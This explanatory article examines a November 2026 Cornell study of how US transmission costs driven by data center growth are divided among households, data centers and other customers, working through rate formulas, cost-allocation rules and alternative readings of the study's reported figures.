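# The November 2026 Cornell study of who pays for data center grid costs

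## How the cost of a new power line reaches a household bill

In November 2026 Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University published a study in *Nature Energy* on how four US power grids divide the cost of new transmission among households, data centers and other customers. Transmission consists of the high-voltage lines and substations that carry power from generators to local networks and to very large customers. Data centers, which house the computers behind AI and other online services, now lead the growth in US electricity demand, and the largest can draw as much power as a mid-sized city. Serving data centers often requires new lines. Most of the cost of a new line is pooled and shared among all customers, and Feng and You argue that formulas based on past use charge households too much of it. The utility's spending passes through several stages before it reaches a household's bill,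 some under federal control and some under state control.

### The parts of a bill and who sets them

A US electricity bill covers generation, transmission (moving power in bulk) and distribution (the local poles and lower-voltage wires that bring it to the door). The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, puts the average split at 58% generation, 13% transmission and 29% distribution, with wide variation among utilities. The average US price in 2025 was 13.63 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*, so a 13% share for transmission would be a little under 2 cents. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group (2026) found that investor-owned utilities spent more on transmission and distribution in 2024 than in 2019, after inflation, while their generation costs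 fell. Aging equipment was one reason, so data centers cannot account for all of the increase.

Households paid 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, while industrial customers paid 8.62 cents. Much of that gap exists because large customers take power at high voltage and make little or no use of the local wires. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, point out that the biggest data centers connect directly to the transmission network and therefore mainly owe a share of transmission and generation costs. A low price per kilowatt-hour does not prove that a customer is subsidized. The dispute is over the costs that data centers and households share.

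The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. State utility commissions regulate local distribution and most retail rates. *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 1* (Kershaw, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a sponsored report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, describes how transmission costs reach customers in two steps. First, FERC approves how much a line's owner may collect and how to divide that amount among the utilities and power retailers that serve customers. The state then decides which of those customers pay. It cannot refuse to pass the cost on, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that states must let utilities recover FERC-approved charges.

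In much of the country, a regional grid operator, such as PJM in the Mid-Atlantic, also runs the transmission network and wholesale market. These operators plan regional lines but do not set retail rates. The Southeast and most of the West have no such operator. There, a single utility usually generates, transmits and delivers the power, and the state sets the price for all three services.

Large data centers have strained the boundary between federal and state authority. In June 2026 FERC opened proceedings that require each regional grid operator under its authority to defend its rules for large new customers or propose better ones, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). In its order to PJM, FERC listed the risk of cost shifting among its concerns, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data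 Center Development*. Ratepayer advocates from five states replied that the order failed to address who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for curtailing large customers that lack matching new generation, partly because it found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

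### From construction to a yearly charge

A utility that spends $1 billion on a line does not bill its customers for $1 billion. It adds the line to its rate base, the value of the equipment on which regulators allow it to earn a return, and recovers the money over decades. The amount it may collect in a year is its revenue requirement, for which Kershaw and colleagues give the standard formula:

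R = O + (r × B) + D + T

R is the revenue requirement, O is operating expenses, r is the allowed rate of return, B is the rate base after depreciation to date, D is the year's depreciation and T is taxes.

In a hypothetical example, a new line costs $1 billion, and regulators allow a 7% return and spread the depreciation evenly over 40 years. In the first year, the return is $70 million and the depreciation is $25 million. With another $10 million for operations and $15 million for taxes, customers owe $120 million. The rate base then falls to $975 million, which lowers the next year's return to $68.25 million. The line's charge keeps falling each year, though a utility's total charges may still rise if it keeps building. For simplicity, the line's charge stays at $120 million a year in the figures below.

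Kershaw and colleagues report that regulators usually assign transmission equipment a life of 40 to 50 years. The special contracts that states now require of very large customers commonly run for 10 to 20 years, so a line can outlast the commitment of the customer it was built for by decades. FERC also routinely lets owners earn a return on a line during construction, so customers may start paying for it before it carries any power.

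Most owners of federally regulated transmission recover their costs through formula rates. FERC approves the formula once, and the owner enters new costs every year without a full rate case. This speeds up recovery and makes investment less risky. It also weakens the pressure to hold costs down, since FERC presumes that the costs entered are prudent and objectors must show otherwise.

### Dividing the charge

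The $120 million is divided first among utilities and then among customer classes, the groups billed under the same rates. Utilities usually divide it by load ratio share, in which each pays in proportion to its coincident peak, its customers' demand when demand on the whole system is highest. The method uses peak demand because engineers size the network for its busiest hours. FERC accepts a single yearly peak, an average of three monthly peaks or an average of all twelve. The cost of a local line normally stays within the owner's zone, while the cost of a regional line is spread more widely.

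If one utility serves the whole area in the example, its customers pay the full $120 million, and the state commission decides how to divide it among them. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the consultancy E3 that the Data Center Coalition funded, describes the usual procedure. Analysts sort costs by function, such as transmission or distribution. They then identify what drives each cost (energy used, peak demand or the number of customers) and assign it to customer classes by that measure.

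Suppose that at last year's peak households drew 5,000 megawatts, other businesses 4,000 and data centers 1,000. Households then pay 50% of the cost ($60 million), other businesses 40% ($48 million) and data centers 10% ($12 million). The line's purpose does not affect these shares, so households would pay half even if the utility built it only because data centers needed it.

The last stage turns each class's share into a rate. Two million households that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay an extra 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $30 a year per household. Large customers commonly pay part of their bill based on their peak demand in kilowatts. For the data centers, $12 million spread over 1,000 megawatts of peak demand is $12 per kilowatt a year, or $1 a month.

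Some grid operators divide costs by total energy use instead of peak demand. California's does this for its high-voltage lines, and the Midwest's does it for some of its regional projects. In the example, households use 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If other businesses also use 20 billion and data centers, which run day and night, use 8 billion, dividing the cost by energy would charge households $50 million, other businesses $50 million and data centers $20 million. Data centers would pay two-thirds more than they would under the peak-based split. Dividing by peak demand also rewards any customer that can cut its use in the few hours that count, an issue that has become urgent in Texas.

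### When the shares change

If the data centers triple their peak demand to 3,000 megawatts while everyone else's stays the same, the system peak rises to 12,000 megawatts and their share of it rises to 25%.

| Customer class | Old peak demand | Yearly charge, old shares | New peak demand | Yearly charge, new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 5,000 MW (50%) | $60 million | 5,000 MW (41.7%) | $50 million |
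| Other businesses | 4,000 MW (40%) | $48 million | 4,000 MW (33.3%) | $40 million |
| Data centers | 1,000 MW (10%) | $12 million | 3,000 MW (25%) | $30 million |

The new charges apply only after regulators update each customer class's share of costs. Until then, data centers pay $18 million a year less than their current demand would imply, while households pay $10 million more and other businesses $8 million more. A three-year delay would cost households $30 million in total. The annual true-up in a formula rate reconciles what the utility spent with what it collected, but it doesn't correct these differences because it doesn't change how costs are divided among classes.

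The delay can arise at both levels of regulation. Kershaw and colleagues describe a simplified case in which a region plans a line five to ten years before a one-gigawatt data center opens. The planners count the data center in the demand forecast that justifies the line. But the formula that first divides the cost uses historical peaks, which don't include the data center, and the local zone's share rises only as later peaks enter the record. Within the state, the class shares then stay the same until the commission adopts new ones. Even Beer and colleagues, whose funder represents data centers, warn that demand is growing faster than rate cases can follow and call for more frequent updates.

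An update also changes what each group pays for the existing grid, because the same shares apply to its cost. Suppose the older lines in the example cost $600 million a year. Before the new line, households paid half of that, or $300 million. Once the line is in service but the shares have not been updated, they pay half of $720 million, or $360 million. After the update they pay 41.7% of $720 million, which is $300 million again. The data centers' payments rise from $60 million before the line to $180 million after the update, an increase equal to the line's entire annual cost. Households would end up paying less than they did at the start if the existing grid cost more than $600 million a year, and more if it cost less.

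For this reason Beer and colleagues distinguish a cost shift, in which one group pays costs that another group caused, from a change in rates. New customers can lower everyone's rates if they bring in more revenue than they add in cost. Xie and colleagues agree that this can happen but doubt that it always will with the largest data centers, because utilities may build well ahead of demand, some projects will arrive late or never, and new equipment costs far more than the old equipment already on the books. In the example, if the data centers never grow past 1,000 megawatts, the shares stay the same and households go on paying $360 million.

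### Cost causation and "beneficiary pays"

Regulators justify these divisions by two principles. Under cost causation, whoever makes a cost necessary should pay it. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Garcia (2026) treated this principle as part of the legal requirement that rates be "just and reasonable" in *City Utilities of Springfield, Missouri, et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Under "beneficiary pays", those who gain from a line should share its cost. Courts regard this as an extension of cost causation, reasoning that an owner might never have built the line without expecting the beneficiaries to contribute.

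FERC added both ideas to its regional planning rules in Order 1000 (2011). The order requires each party's share of the costs to be at least "roughly commensurate" with its estimated benefits. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, said in 2023 that the stated purpose of this requirement is to prevent subsidies. *The Law and Economics of Transmission Planning and Cost Allocation* (2025) notes that FERC kept the requirement in Order 1920, its 2024 rule on long-term planning.

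The two principles can produce different bills for the invented line. Under strict cost causation, data centers would pay the full $120 million. If the line also relieves congestion or keeps power flowing when another line fails, households benefit too and would pay part of the cost under the second principle. Their share depends on an estimate of those benefits, and some, such as resilience in extreme weather, are hard to price.

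Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, gives the example of a data center that opens 50 yards from a substation. The data center should clearly pay for the 50 yards of wire, an arrangement known as direct assignment. But if the substation needs enlarging, all customers will probably share the cost, because the work becomes part of a grid that everyone uses. An agreement between Amazon and the utility AES Ohio divided costs in a similar way. Amazon took on about $9 million for substations and direct connections, while about $22 million of network upgrades was to go into the utility's general transmission rates. Ohio's consumer advocate objected that nothing showed other customers needed the upgrades or would benefit from them. FERC approved the agreement and left that objection for a later rate proceeding. The agreement does assume that Amazon will use enough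 power for at least ten years to cover the upgrades through its ordinary charges.

Showing who caused an upgrade is no easier than showing who benefits from it. A data center causes an upgrade if the utility would not have built it otherwise, and Xie and colleagues observe that the parties often disagree about whether it would have. For example, a utility may replace an old line with a larger one partly to serve a data center and partly because the line was due for replacement anyway.

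The use of a line can change after it is built, too. In Garcia's case, the grid operator for the central United States had charged local customers 67% of the cost of four transmission facilities in Kansas, a share set by voltage. Wind farms then multiplied in the area. Plants that did not serve local customers came to account for between 73% and 96% of the flow from local generators on each facility, compared with an average of about 27% for facilities of that type. The operator first sought a remedy in 2021. In 2024, FERC approved spreading the remaining costs across the region, and the court upheld that decision in August 2026. Opponents had argued that the Kansas zone was already a net beneficiary of the regional system, and that nobody had measured the gain to each of the other zones. The court replied that the law requires a rough match between costs and benefits. Under that standard,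 some customers can still be charged for equipment that does little for them.

FERC allows a more exact approach, in which a transmission owner charges a customer the cost of the expansion it requires if that is higher than the average cost of the system. In a 2020 agreement for a municipal utility in Nevada, the expansion rate was about $10 per kilowatt a month, compared with an average rate of about $2.50. Such rates remain rare because the owner has to document the costs the customer caused. In 2025 FERC rejected a proposed rate like this for a new data center, citing thin cost evidence and the lack of any transmission charge after the first five years.

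Because so much is left to judgment, the result depends partly on who takes part in the rate case. Data center companies can hire specialists in cost allocation. Kury notes that every state except Georgia, Idaho and Louisiana has an official consumer advocate, but many of these offices must represent all customers without bias. They can press the utility to spend less, but the law may bar them from arguing that households should pay a smaller share.

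## What the Cornell study measured and found

Feng and You published their article on November 9, 2026. For each group of customers, they compared the cost of the new transmission that the group made necessary with the share of the total cost that utilities charged to it. They also estimated how much data centers had raised wholesale prices (the prices at which generators sell power in bulk) and which households felt the added costs most. News reports on the study give the same main sums but differ on one of its most quoted findings, a 76% gap between rural and urban households.

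### The grids and the data

According to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest*, the fullest of these reports, Feng and You examined the growth of energy demand and infrastructure projects on four major US grids between 2020 and 2025. They combined this with data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers across the country. Kantra's article for the technology site Techlicious, *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, lists areas the grids serve: northern Virginia, Dallas–Fort Worth, the Midwest and the southern San Francisco Bay Area.

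PJM runs the grid in Northern Virginia, and ERCOT runs it in most of Texas, including Dallas–Fort Worth. The other two operators are probably MISO, the main one in the Midwest, and CAISO, which covers most of California. The analysis of wholesale prices seems to have covered more regions, since Feng and You also have results for New York and New England, which each have their own operator.

The four grids don't all use the same rule for dividing transmission costs, so the share that data centers pay could vary a good deal from one grid to the next. The published totals combine all four grids and don't show any such differences.

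Including proposed data centers makes sense because utilities plan for them years ahead, but it is uncertain which of them will open. Data centers run services such as video streaming and online banking as well as AI. Kantra cites a projection that data centers could use up to 17% of US electricity by 2030, with AI responsible for as much as 80% of that.

### Costs attributed and costs charged

CBS News reported that transmission spending on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. Feng and You attributed $8.25 billion of the 2025 total (about 24%) to data centers and just under $3.5 billion (about 10%) to households. The amounts charged to the two groups were very different from these.

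| Customer group | Cost attributed to the group, 2025 | Amount charged to the group | Charge as a share of attributed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $8.25 billion | $3.12 billion | 38% |
| Households | just under $3.5 billion | more than $16 billion | more than 450% |

Data centers paid $5.13 billion less than the cost attributed to them. Kantra wrote that other customers covered the difference and that households bore a substantial share of it. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), which drew on the university's announcement and the CBS report, made the stronger claim that the $5.13 billion fell "largely on residents". Households paid at least $12.5 billion more than the cost attributed to them, over twice the data centers' shortfall, so data centers can't account for all of it.

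Fengqi You explained the shortfall to reporters as a chicken-and-egg problem. A data center cannot open until the utility has expanded the grid, but "before they build, they're not using energy." This delays updates to cost shares, and in the hypothetical example of the $1 billion line, the delay costs households $10 million a year.

The $2 billion and $34.2 billion figures could be yearly spending or running totals. If they are yearly, spending grew 17-fold in five years. If they are running totals of projects approved or built since the start of the period, the four grids added an average of $6.4 billion a year after 2020, and no single year's spending reached $34.2 billion. CBS News and Bot Mutiny both wrote as though the figures were yearly, but neither said what kinds of project Feng and You counted, or whether they counted a project when the operator approved it, when the utility paid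 for it or when it entered service.

Utilities recover the cost of a line over decades, so the $16 billion "billed" to households may be their assigned share of the total cost, most of which they will pay in later years, rather than money that utilities collected from them in 2025.

### How the figures could have been calculated

To get these results, Feng and You had to decide which group made each project necessary, work out what each group paid, and separate the effect of data centers on wholesale prices from everything else that affects those prices. Neither CBS News nor Kantra explains how Feng and You did any of this. Each step can be done in more than one reasonable way, and the choice can change the results.

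A utility might spend $50 million on a line to a data center campus, $20 million on a substation for a new suburb and $30 million on replacing a worn-out line. A researcher who reads the plans for each project would attribute $50 million to data centers and $20 million to households, and would need another way to allocate the cost of the replacement. Another researcher might divide the whole $100 million according to growth in peak demand. If data centers accounted for 80% of that growth and households for 10%, data centers would be responsible for $80 million and households for $10 million.

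The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, used the first approach when it went through utility filings to identify the transmission costs of connecting data centers in seven PJM states. Feng and You criticize the current formulas for following past consumption instead of new growth, so they may have used something closer to the second. Attributing costs by growth would also help explain why the households' figure is so low, if household demand rose only a little in those years. But it would make data centers responsible for part of the cost of replacing old equipment, which utilities would have had to replace anyway.

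What data centers paid is also hard to establish because no public record shows it. According to Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest*, federal surveys of electricity sales generally sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so they don't count data centers separately. Many large data centers also buy power under confidential contracts. *Confronting and addressing rising energy bills linked to data centers*, from the think tank Brookings, cites those contracts as one reason it is hard to tell how much of the grid cost the public bears. The $3.12 billion is therefore almost certainly an estimate. Researchers usually produce such a figure by estimating how much power data centers use and then applying each grid's rule for dividing costs.

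Estimates of data centers' power use vary widely. Grist describes a Harvard-led study that located 403 of the largest data centers in the country and estimated their electricity use from their power capacity. By that estimate, the 142 in Virginia used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in the state, estimated that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Dominion serves only part of the state and the Harvard-led team left out sites it could not verify. Even so, a researcher who started from the lower figure would calculate a much smaller payment by data centers than one who started from the higher.

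The rule for dividing costs matters as much. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models the Texas grid. In the model, data centers pay about $0.82 billion of the $2.72 billion yearly transmission revenue requirement when the formula counts their peak demand. When the formula leaves data centers out, the household transmission charge rises from 0.520 to 0.747 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 44% increase, although the grid and its total cost stay the same.

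News reports on Feng and You's work describe formulas based on past energy consumption, whereas most US utilities divide transmission costs by peak demand. The reports may just be loosely worded. If Feng and You did use energy consumption for a grid that uses peak demand, they probably overstated what data centers paid there, since data centers usually pay more when costs are divided by energy consumption. Correcting such an error would make the shortfall larger.

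Feng and You estimated that data centers had raised wholesale prices by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area in 2025, with smaller effects in other regions. There are two common ways to make such an estimate, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone which one was used. One is to simulate the market with and without the data centers' demand. The result then depends on what the researcher assumes about the market without data centers, since power companies might have built fewer plants or closed more of them. The other is to compare places and years with more and fewer data centers, which requires separating their effect from changes in fuel prices, weather and the supply of power plants.

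### Costs that cross state lines

Feng and You found that households can pay for data centers far from where they live. Residents of New Jersey and Pennsylvania helped pay for upgrades tied to data center growth in Virginia, according to CBS News, and Kantra also lists Ohio. All of these states are wholly or mostly within PJM, which spreads part of the cost of regional lines across its whole territory. Cost-sharing rules also spread costs over shorter distances. Most data centers are near large cities, but the surrounding suburbs and countryside pay part of the cost.

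The researchers argue that some states are paying for infrastructure "they neither contribute to nor benefit from". It is plausible that these states did not cause the costs if a line would not exist without the data centers in Virginia. The claim that they do not benefit is more open to dispute, because FERC could approve PJM's method only if it judged costs to be "roughly commensurate" with benefits. A new line in Virginia may make supply in Pennsylvania somewhat more reliable, but it is unclear whether that is worth what Pennsylvanians pay.

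Feng and You also compared the cost increases with how much people in each state use generative AI. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest cost increases linked to data centers and some of the lowest rates of AI use. The researchers called this a "paradoxical mismatch".

West Virginia fits the description well. Mountain State Spotlight, a newsroom in the state, reported in *regional data centers increase power costs* (October 2025) that West Virginians were paying for data center demand through the regional grid, although the state had no major data center development of its own. The article also attributed the state's high electricity prices to its reliance on coal when cheaper sources are available and to a falling population, which leaves fewer people to share the costs. An increase in a West Virginian's total bill is therefore a poor measure of what data centers added to it.

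Ohio is different because it has large data centers of its own, including those Amazon agreed to connect to AES Ohio's network. Data centers in Ohio cause some of the grid costs that Ohioans pay, and they also bring the state construction work and tax revenue.

The argument that costs should match AI use is about fairness and goes beyond the principles regulators apply. Under cost causation, the data center owes the money wherever its users live. Under "beneficiary pays", the benefits that count come from the power line, such as fewer outages or cheaper electricity, not from the software the data center runs. A commission could not lower West Virginia's share on the ground that few people there use chatbots. The comparison is more relevant to legislators, who may ask whether the people paying for AI's growth benefit from it. But a state average is a poor guide to individual households, and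 people who never use a chatbot may still benefit from AI through their employer, bank or hospital.

### Energy burden and the 76% figure

Energy burden is the share of a household's income that it spends on energy. Researchers commonly treat a burden above 6% as high. A household that earns $26,000 a year and spends $1,500 on energy has a burden of 5.8%, and a $100 increase raises it to 6.2%. For a household with the same bill and an income of $100,000, the increase raises the burden from 1.5% to 1.6%. An equal charge on every household therefore raises the burden most for those with low incomes.

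Feng and You concluded that lower-income and rural households bore the heaviest burden, and the number that most news reports attached to this finding is 76%. The reports don't agree on what it measures:

- CBS News reported that residents of rural and lower-income areas in some cases faced increases in energy costs 76% larger than those of urban residents.
- La Opinión's *Estudio revela quiénes pagan más por la electricidad* (2026), from a Spanish-language newspaper in Los Angeles, referred to an economic impact up to 76% greater in some communities.
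- Infobae's *Los centros de datos de IA castigan con facturas hasta un 76%* (2026), from an Argentine news site, gave much the same account as CBS News in its text, but its headline had the bills themselves up to 76% higher.
- According to Kantra, the figure concerns households whose energy costs exceed 6% of their income. The proportion of such households rose 76% more in rural areas than in urban ones.

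La Opinión and Infobae both quote remarks that Fengqi You made to CBS News and appear to rely on its report, so they add little independent support for the CBS version. The main disagreement is between CBS News and Kantra. The invented figures below show how far apart the readings are. In every case, urban and rural households start out spending $1,500 a year on energy, and the urban bill rises by $100.

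| Reading | Urban households | Rural households |
|---|---|---|
| The increase in cost is 76% larger (CBS News) | Bill rises by $100 to $1,600 | Bill rises by $176 to $1,676 |
| The bill itself is 76% higher (Infobae's headline) | Bill rises by $100 to $1,600 | Bill rises by $1,316 to $2,816 |
| The rise in the share of households above 6% is 76% larger (Kantra) | Share rises by 5 points, from 10% to 15% | Share rises by 8.8 points, from 20% to 28.8% |

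On Kantra's reading, rural bills may have risen no faster than urban ones. If every bill in both places rises from $1,500 to $1,600, the income below which a household spends more than 6% on energy rises from $25,000 to about $26,700. Households with incomes between those two figures cross the 6% line. If 50 of every 1,000 urban households and 88 of every 1,000 rural ones are in that range, the share of households over the line rises 76% more in rural areas because of incomes alone, since every household pays the same extra $100.

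Kantra's version is probably the accurate one. It includes a threshold and a specific thing to count, details that a reporter is more likely to drop from a summary than to add. It also fits better with how utilities set prices. Households with the same utility normally pay the same residential rate in town and country, so rural bills could rise 76% more only if there were large, widespread differences in how much power people use or in which utility serves them. Some differences do exist, since many rural households buy from small cooperatives with their own rates.

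Kantra's "76% more" could refer to the increase in percentage points or to the proportional increase. In the table, the rural share rises by more percentage points than the urban share (8.8 against 5) but by a smaller proportion of its starting level (44% against 50%), because more rural households were above the line to begin with. Neither Kantra nor CBS News makes clear whether Feng and You isolated the part of the change that data centers caused. Energy burden also rises when incomes fall or heating fuel becomes more expensive, and those changes may affect rural areas differently from cities.

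The more general finding that poorer households feel these costs most still holds, because a cost added to everyone's bill takes a larger share of a smaller income. In the invented example, the extra $30 a year per household is 0.1% of a $30,000 income and 0.03% of a $100,000 income. The 76% figure does not show that data centers raised rural bills by 76%, or that rural bills are now 76% higher than urban ones.

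### Jobs, incentives and recommendations

Feng and You also looked at what communities gain. According to Kantra, they estimate that one gigawatt of data centers could support about 15,000 jobs across the economy, with an average of 2,700 tied directly to the data centers. The rest, more than four-fifths, are indirect jobs, such as those at suppliers or at businesses where workers spend their wages. Estimates of indirect jobs depend heavily on the economic model and often count people who would have found other work.

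The Cornell study found large differences in how much worker income states gained for each dollar they spent on incentives for developers. California gained $180, and Virginia gained $2. A high ratio can reflect small incentives as much as large benefits. If data centers brought $180 million in worker income to each of two states, a state that spent $1 million to attract them would have a ratio of 180, while one that spent $90 million would have a ratio of 2. States also receive only the taxes on worker income, not the income itself.

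The researchers recommend that data centers either use less power when regional demand peaks or pay states directly for the demand they add to the grid. The researchers estimate that data centers would need to reduce their use for only 22 hours a year.

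## What the $16 billion figure shows and does not show

The $16 billion that utilities billed to households is about 47% of the $34.2 billion in total transmission spending that Feng and You counted on the four grids. It is not a share of the $8.25 billion that they attributed to data centers. News reports have tended to confuse the two. CBS News wrote that residential customers paid "huge fractions" of the spending on transmission built for data centers. Kantra wrote that households were "covering most of the bill" for the surge in grid spending, but they would have had to pay more than $17.1 billion to cover most of the total. The published totals don't show how much of the data centers' $8.25 billion households paid.

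### What the remainders contain

| Customer group | Attributed to the group | Billed to the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $8.25 billion (24%) | $3.12 billion (9%) | $5.13 billion less |
| Households | just under $3.5 billion (10%) | more than $16 billion (47%) | at least $12.5 billion more |
| Remainder | about $22.5 billion (66%) | about $15 billion (44%) | about $7.4 billion less |
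| Total | $34.2 billion | $34.2 billion | |

The remainders come from subtraction, assuming that utilities billed the full $34.2 billion to someone. Utilities presumably billed the $15 billion to shops, offices, factories, schools and other customers that are neither households nor data centers.

Some of the $22.5 billion must have paid for lines that those same businesses and institutions made necessary. The rest probably paid for work that no group's growth caused, such as replacing old equipment. The Brattle Group's *Annual U.S. Transmission Investments 1996-2024* (2025) attributes half of US transmission investment to utilities' own local criteria, chiefly aging equipment. The same share of $34.2 billion would be $17.1 billion. About 70% of US transmission lines are at least 25 years old, according to T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*, which summarizes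 a Columbia University review of the research. Google's philanthropic arm supported that review.

The Columbia researchers also estimate that data centers account for about 55% of the new peak demand expected over the next five years. If data centers caused the same share of growth-related spending on the four grids, their $8.25 billion would mean that this spending totaled $15 billion. Households account for $3.5 billion of that total, so other businesses would account for a little over $3 billion. About $19 billion of the $34.2 billion would be unrelated to growth, which is close to the $17.1 billion that Brattle's figure implies.

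Both estimates apply national averages to four grids, and some projects built under local criteria connect data centers. Still, the estimates suggest that most of the unexplained $22.5 billion paid for equipment that serves everyone.

### The household share of the data centers' costs

Utilities billed about $31.1 billion to customers other than data centers, and households paid $16 billion of that, or 51%. The simplest assumption is that households also covered 51% of the data centers' $5.13 billion shortfall. That would be about $2.6 billion, or 32% of the $8.25 billion, compared with the 38% that data centers paid. Feng and You do not report the 32% figure, which is calculated here from the published totals. Households would have paid most of the $8.25 billion only if they had covered about 80% of the shortfall.

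The 38% figure treats everything data centers paid as payment toward their own costs. In practice, utilities pool the cost of most lines, so a data center's payment also helps cover lines built for other customers. If each group's share was the same for every project, data centers paid 9% of the $8.25 billion and households paid 47%.

One could also argue that households covered the whole $5.13 billion. If other businesses caused all of the unexplained $22.5 billion, they paid $7.4 billion less than their own costs and so covered none of the data centers' costs.

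| Assumption | Data centers paid | Households paid | Other customers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers' payments went to their own costs, and others split the shortfall in proportion to their bills | $3.1 billion (38%) | $2.6 billion (32%) | $2.5 billion (30%) |
| Every group paid the same share of every project | $0.8 billion (9%) | $3.9 billion (47%) | $3.6 billion (44%) |
| Households covered the entire shortfall | $3.1 billion (38%) | $5.1 billion (62%) | none |

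Only the last assumption supports the claim that households bore most of the cost, and it is the least plausible. It requires other businesses to have caused nearly three times as much new transmission as data centers did, at a time when data centers led the growth in demand. The pooled calculation is closest to how transmission billing works. Under it, households pay the largest share of the data centers' costs, but just under half.

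### Yearly charges and total investment

If "billed" means charged in 2025, the $16 billion would have raised household bills sharply. The four grids serve very roughly 65 million households, so the average would be about $250 each for new lines alone. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year at the 2025 average price pays $1,730. At the national average share of 13%, about $225 of that pays for transmission, including both old and new lines.

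Utilities' requests for higher rates also make $16 billion seem too high for a single year. Investor-owned utilities across the country asked regulators for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, the most since the mid-1980s, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*. Regulators approved about two-thirds of what they considered, and much of the cost has yet to reach bills. Some transmission charges go through federal formula rates instead of these requests. Even so, the $18 billion was a national total for all purposes, while the $16 billion covers only transmission for households on four grids.

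The $34.2 billion is therefore almost certainly investment, and the $16 billion is the share that households will repay over decades. Bot Mutiny, a weak source, also calls the larger figure "transmission investment".

A standard formula, the same one used for a mortgage with equal payments, turns an investment into a yearly charge:

A = I × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

The Texas model in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* uses an 8% yearly return over 40 years, which makes the yearly charge about 8.4% of the investment. At that rate, $34.2 billion of investment adds about $2.9 billion a year to customers' bills in total. Households' 47% share would be about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly $20 per household.

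The formula leaves out operating costs and taxes, and utilities usually collect more in a line's early years than in its later ones. The hypothetical $1 billion line described earlier cost customers $120 million in its first year, or 12% of the investment. At that rate, the $34.2 billion would add about $4.1 billion in the first year, still far less than the amount invested.

The long repayment period also raises the total cost of the lines. Forty payments of $2.9 billion come to about $115 billion, more than three times the investment, because customers repay the money plus a return on it. Inflation will make the later payments worth much less than the early ones.

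The data centers' shortfall shrinks in the same way, from an investment of $5.13 billion to a charge of about $430 million a year. Households would pay $220 million to $430 million of that, or about $3 to $7 per household, depending on which of the three assumptions about the split is right. The per-household figures are averages across four very large regions, and some local areas will pay much more. The estimate covers only the projects in the 2025 total, so later projects will add to it, and it excludes any effect of data centers on wholesale prices.

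### The $2 billion starting point

If the $2 billion for 2020 and the $34.2 billion for 2025 were yearly totals for all transmission, both would be inconsistent with other published figures.

The Brattle Group found that annual US transmission investment had passed $30 billion by 2024. The four grids, assuming they are PJM, MISO, ERCOT and CAISO, carried an average load of about 254,000 megawatts in 2025, according to FERC's *State of the Markets 2025* (2026). That is about 55% of US electricity demand. If investment were proportional to demand, it would total around $17 billion a year across the four grids, half the figure for 2025.

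The 2020 figure is too low by a wider margin. *Transmission infrastructure investment reaches record high*, an undated Daily Energy Insider article from a time when national spending was lower, put transmission investment by investor-owned companies at $20.1 billion. A 55% share of that is about $11 billion, more than five times the $2 billion that CBS News reported.

National spending also grew far more slowly than 17-fold. Investment in transmission and distribution rose 50% between 2019 and 2023, according to T&D World. Power Magazine reports that investor-owned utilities nearly doubled their spending on generation after 2020 and that generation's share of their capital spending rose from 24% to 30%, which implies that their other spending, including transmission, rose by a little under half. S&P Global (2025) put utilities' spending on transmission and distribution at $84.9 billion in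 2025. The four grids' $34.2 billion would be 40% of that, even though distribution usually costs more than transmission and the four grids cover only part of the country.

Feng and You therefore probably counted only some projects, or counted them at a different stage. They may have counted each project's full cost in the year a grid operator approved it. Approvals come in large batches. The Midwest operator's long-range plan alone is due to add more than $30 billion of projects over a decade, according to Brattle. A total based on approvals could jump from $2 billion to $34.2 billion within a few years while construction spending rose much more slowly.

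The figures seem more likely to count projects approved or started in 2025 than to be running totals since 2020. The Union of Concerned Scientists found at least $4.3 billion in data center connection costs in seven PJM states in 2024, and $3 billion more in 2025. If the $8.25 billion attributed to data centers covered everything since 2020, less than $1 billion would remain for all the other years, the rest of PJM and the other three grids.

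The 17-fold increase is therefore poor evidence of how fast transmission spending grew. The choice of projects affects the 38% figure less, because the costs and payments behind it are for the same projects.

### The argument over attribution by growth

Households account for much of the demand on the grid, yet Feng and You attributed only 10% of the new spending to them, probably because they allocated costs according to growth in demand. Under that method, a group whose demand stays flat is assigned none of the cost of a new line, however much power it uses.

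The case for this method rests on cost causation, since growth makes much new construction necessary. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Pricing and Cost Allocation for Data Centers and Large Loads* notes that a single data center can now justify new transmission built solely to serve it. Ordinary shared rates assume that new lines support a region's general development, but the World Economic Forum (2025) observes that very large customers may need transmission tailored to their own projects.

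Charging by growth also gives companies a reason to choose sites where the grid has spare capacity. If other customers pay most of the cost, a developer has little reason to prefer a site that needs $10 million of upgrades over one that needs $200 million.

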